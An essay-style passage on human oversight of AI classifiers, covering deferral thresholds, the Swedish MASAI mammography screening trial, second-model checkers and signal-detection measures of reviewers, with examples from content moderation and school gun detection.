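Giving reviewers fewer cases can also protect their attention. Under deferral, a program acts by itself when its score is high and passes the other cases to a person. Suppose a website's classifier sorts 1,000 comments into abusive and acceptable. It gives 800 of them a score of at least 0.9 for one of the two categories, and 2% of those labels are wrong. Of the other 200 labels, 25% are wrong, for a total of 16 + 50 = 66 errors. If a reviewer checks those 200 comments and corrects 80% of the errors without adding any, 26 errors remain after human review of only a fifth of the comments.

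Even a perfect reviewer would leave 16 errors, because nobody reviews the comments that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Finding those errors would mean reading 800 more comments, or 50 for each error. They could easily include absurd ones. The plankton classifier gave a score of at least 0.90 to more than half of the bubbles and fibres in one dataset, so a rule that sent only lower-scoring cases to a person would have missed all of those.

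The same threshold can also send reviewers very different numbers of cases. In *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tested eight versions of the setup, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but flagging every output with a score below 0.99 would have sent reviewers between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the version.

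With the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of the outputs for review, and 83.6% of the unflagged outputs were correct. When the model was instructed to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the unflagged outputs were correct. About 126 wrong labels would have escaped review with the default setup, compared with about 372 with step-by-step reasoning. A label counts as wrong here if it differs from the one human coders chose, which may itself be mistaken. The scores for step-by-step reasoning are also dubious, because the software may have recorded them before the model reached its final answer. Yorke did not test any reviewers, but the result shows that a technical detail can nearly eliminate human review even when the written rule stays the same.

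One remedy is to check some cases the machine did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for errors in American food assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25. These results depend on assumed rates, including how often reviewers succeed.

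### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and a classifier can work well together comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

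In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, radiologists knew each image's risk score but first examined the image without the software's marks. For scores of 8 and above, they then looked again with the suspicious areas marked. The researchers showed the scores deliberately to make use of the bias they would create. They expected radiologists to overlook fewer cancers in high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

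*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection results and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing and before the next one is due.

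| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

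Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The trial also met its main goal of showing that the new procedure did not lead to over 20% more interval cancers. It did not establish that there were fewer, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", refers to interval cancers, it is too strong.

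Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed in that time. Early treatment may help some of these women, but others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that their cancer would never have harmed them. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

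The radiologists rejected 61% of the software's strongest warnings. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the software marked 490 mammograms as extra high risk. The radiologists were told to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false, and they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

A person also read every image, including the 30,464 in that group with scores of 1 to 7, which yielded only six cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives a reason for caution about leaving low-scoring images to the software. In Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which people had also failed to find at screening.

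### What a school or a website could copy

The trial's 16 radiologists were specialists. Fifteen had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 cases a year. A school district could copy this by sending every alert to the same small team, as Charles County does. Requiring a second reviewer for the highest scores would also cost little.

The time allowed for each review is harder to copy. Lång and colleagues assume about 50 readings an hour, or 72 seconds each. A website can take that long before locking an account, but a school that may have a gunman in the corridor cannot. A false alarm in MASAI also led to more tests rather than an armed response. A website could similarly gather more information by asking a user for an explanation before closing the account, which might have helped the father who photographed his son for the doctor. A school has fewer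 harmless ways to find out more, although someone who knows the student could look at the live video.

No school district could have people watch all the footage from 7,000 cameras, so MASAI's results don't show that footage can safely go unreviewed when a detector raises no alert. Guns are also far rarer in school footage than cancers are in mammograms, so a detector needs a much lower false-alarm rate to give reviewers a similar proportion of real cases.

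Websites could adopt the trial's procedure and test it the same way. They could randomly assign flagged posts to two kinds of review, then have experts examine a sample from each, along with some posts that the classifier did not flag. Schools encounter too few guns for such a trial, but a company that serves many schools could compare how its analysts handle false alarms and planted pictures under two procedures.

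### A second model as checker

A second classifier can check the first one's alerts before a person sees them. This leaves the reviewer with fewer alerts, a larger share of them real, which should help with attention. It doesn't directly make the reviewer more careful or more willing to disagree with the classifiers.

Suppose a checker keeps 95% of the detector's correct alerts and 5% of other pictures. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it cuts the 1,000 false alarms from the million clips to 50, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 15%. If the two programs tend to make the same mistakes and the checker keeps 40% of the false alarms, 400 remain and precision is only about 2%. In both cases, the checker discards one in twenty of the guns the detector found.

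Recent evidence suggests that different models share some mistakes but not all. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check them. The best system found 71 errors and all of them together found 93, so the others caught 22 of the 29 that the best one missed. Litvak had created all seven of the remaining errors by deleting information. The study measured only misses, but pooling every system's reports would also pool their false alarms, and a checker for gun alerts is useful only if it rejects those.

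Asking the same model again is much less useful. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups gave the same label to 908 questions, but that label differed from the human one for 191 of them (21%). Networks with different designs can also make similar errors, as the earlier comparisons of image classifiers showed.

A checker also loses some of its independence if it sees the first program's verdict. Liu and Gao asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. With a false note that a safety check was present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. False notes that a check was missing never reduced their accuracy significantly, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note separately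 raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the smaller gain for another could have been chance.

If image models behave the same way, a checker would be more likely to catch a false gun alert than a false all-clear. Giving the checker the picture without the detector's label would still be safer.

### Measuring a reviewer

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose judging oversight with signal detection theory, which also helped explain why people miss rare objects. The reviewer's task is to detect the machine's errors, so H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct outputs rejected. The formulas for d′ and c stay the same. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and the criterion (c) measures how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs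 before rejecting an output.

A reviewer of gun alerts might receive 240 planted pictures over several weeks, of which 200 are false alarms and 40 show real guns. If the reviewer rejects 190 of the false alarms and 4 of the real guns, H is 0.95 and F is 0.10. The z values are 1.64 and −1.28, so d′ is their difference, 2.93, and c is half their sum with the sign reversed, −0.18. The negative c means that the reviewer leans slightly toward rejecting alerts. If the reviewer had rejected none of the real guns, z(F) would be infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains the usual correction, which adds a half to the number rejected and one to the total, so that F becomes 0.5/41, or 1.2%.

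Suppose the company now tells this reviewer to forward anything doubtful, and the share of real guns rejected drops to 1%. If d′ stays at 2.93, c rises to 0.86 and the reviewer rejects only 73% of false alarms. Among the 1,009 alerts from the million clips, the reviewer then forwards about 274 false alarms instead of 50, while the expected number of rejected guns falls from 0.9 to 0.09. The change is worthwhile only if rejecting a real gun is more than about 280 times as bad as forwarding a false alarm.

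An instruction like this moves the criterion without making the reviewer better at telling a clarinet from a rifle. Sharper pictures or more context could raise d′ and so reduce both kinds of error. The display can also move the criterion unintentionally, though *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that showing people evidence without a recommendation left their criterion about where it was without AI.

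Neither number covers the fifth premise. The officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert would have passed this test, but the police came anyway. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum also describe the difficulty of choosing between simple checklists that may not work and experiments that take a lot of resources. For gun alerts, the reviewer's part of the test would take 20 minutes, at five seconds for each of the 240 planted pictures.
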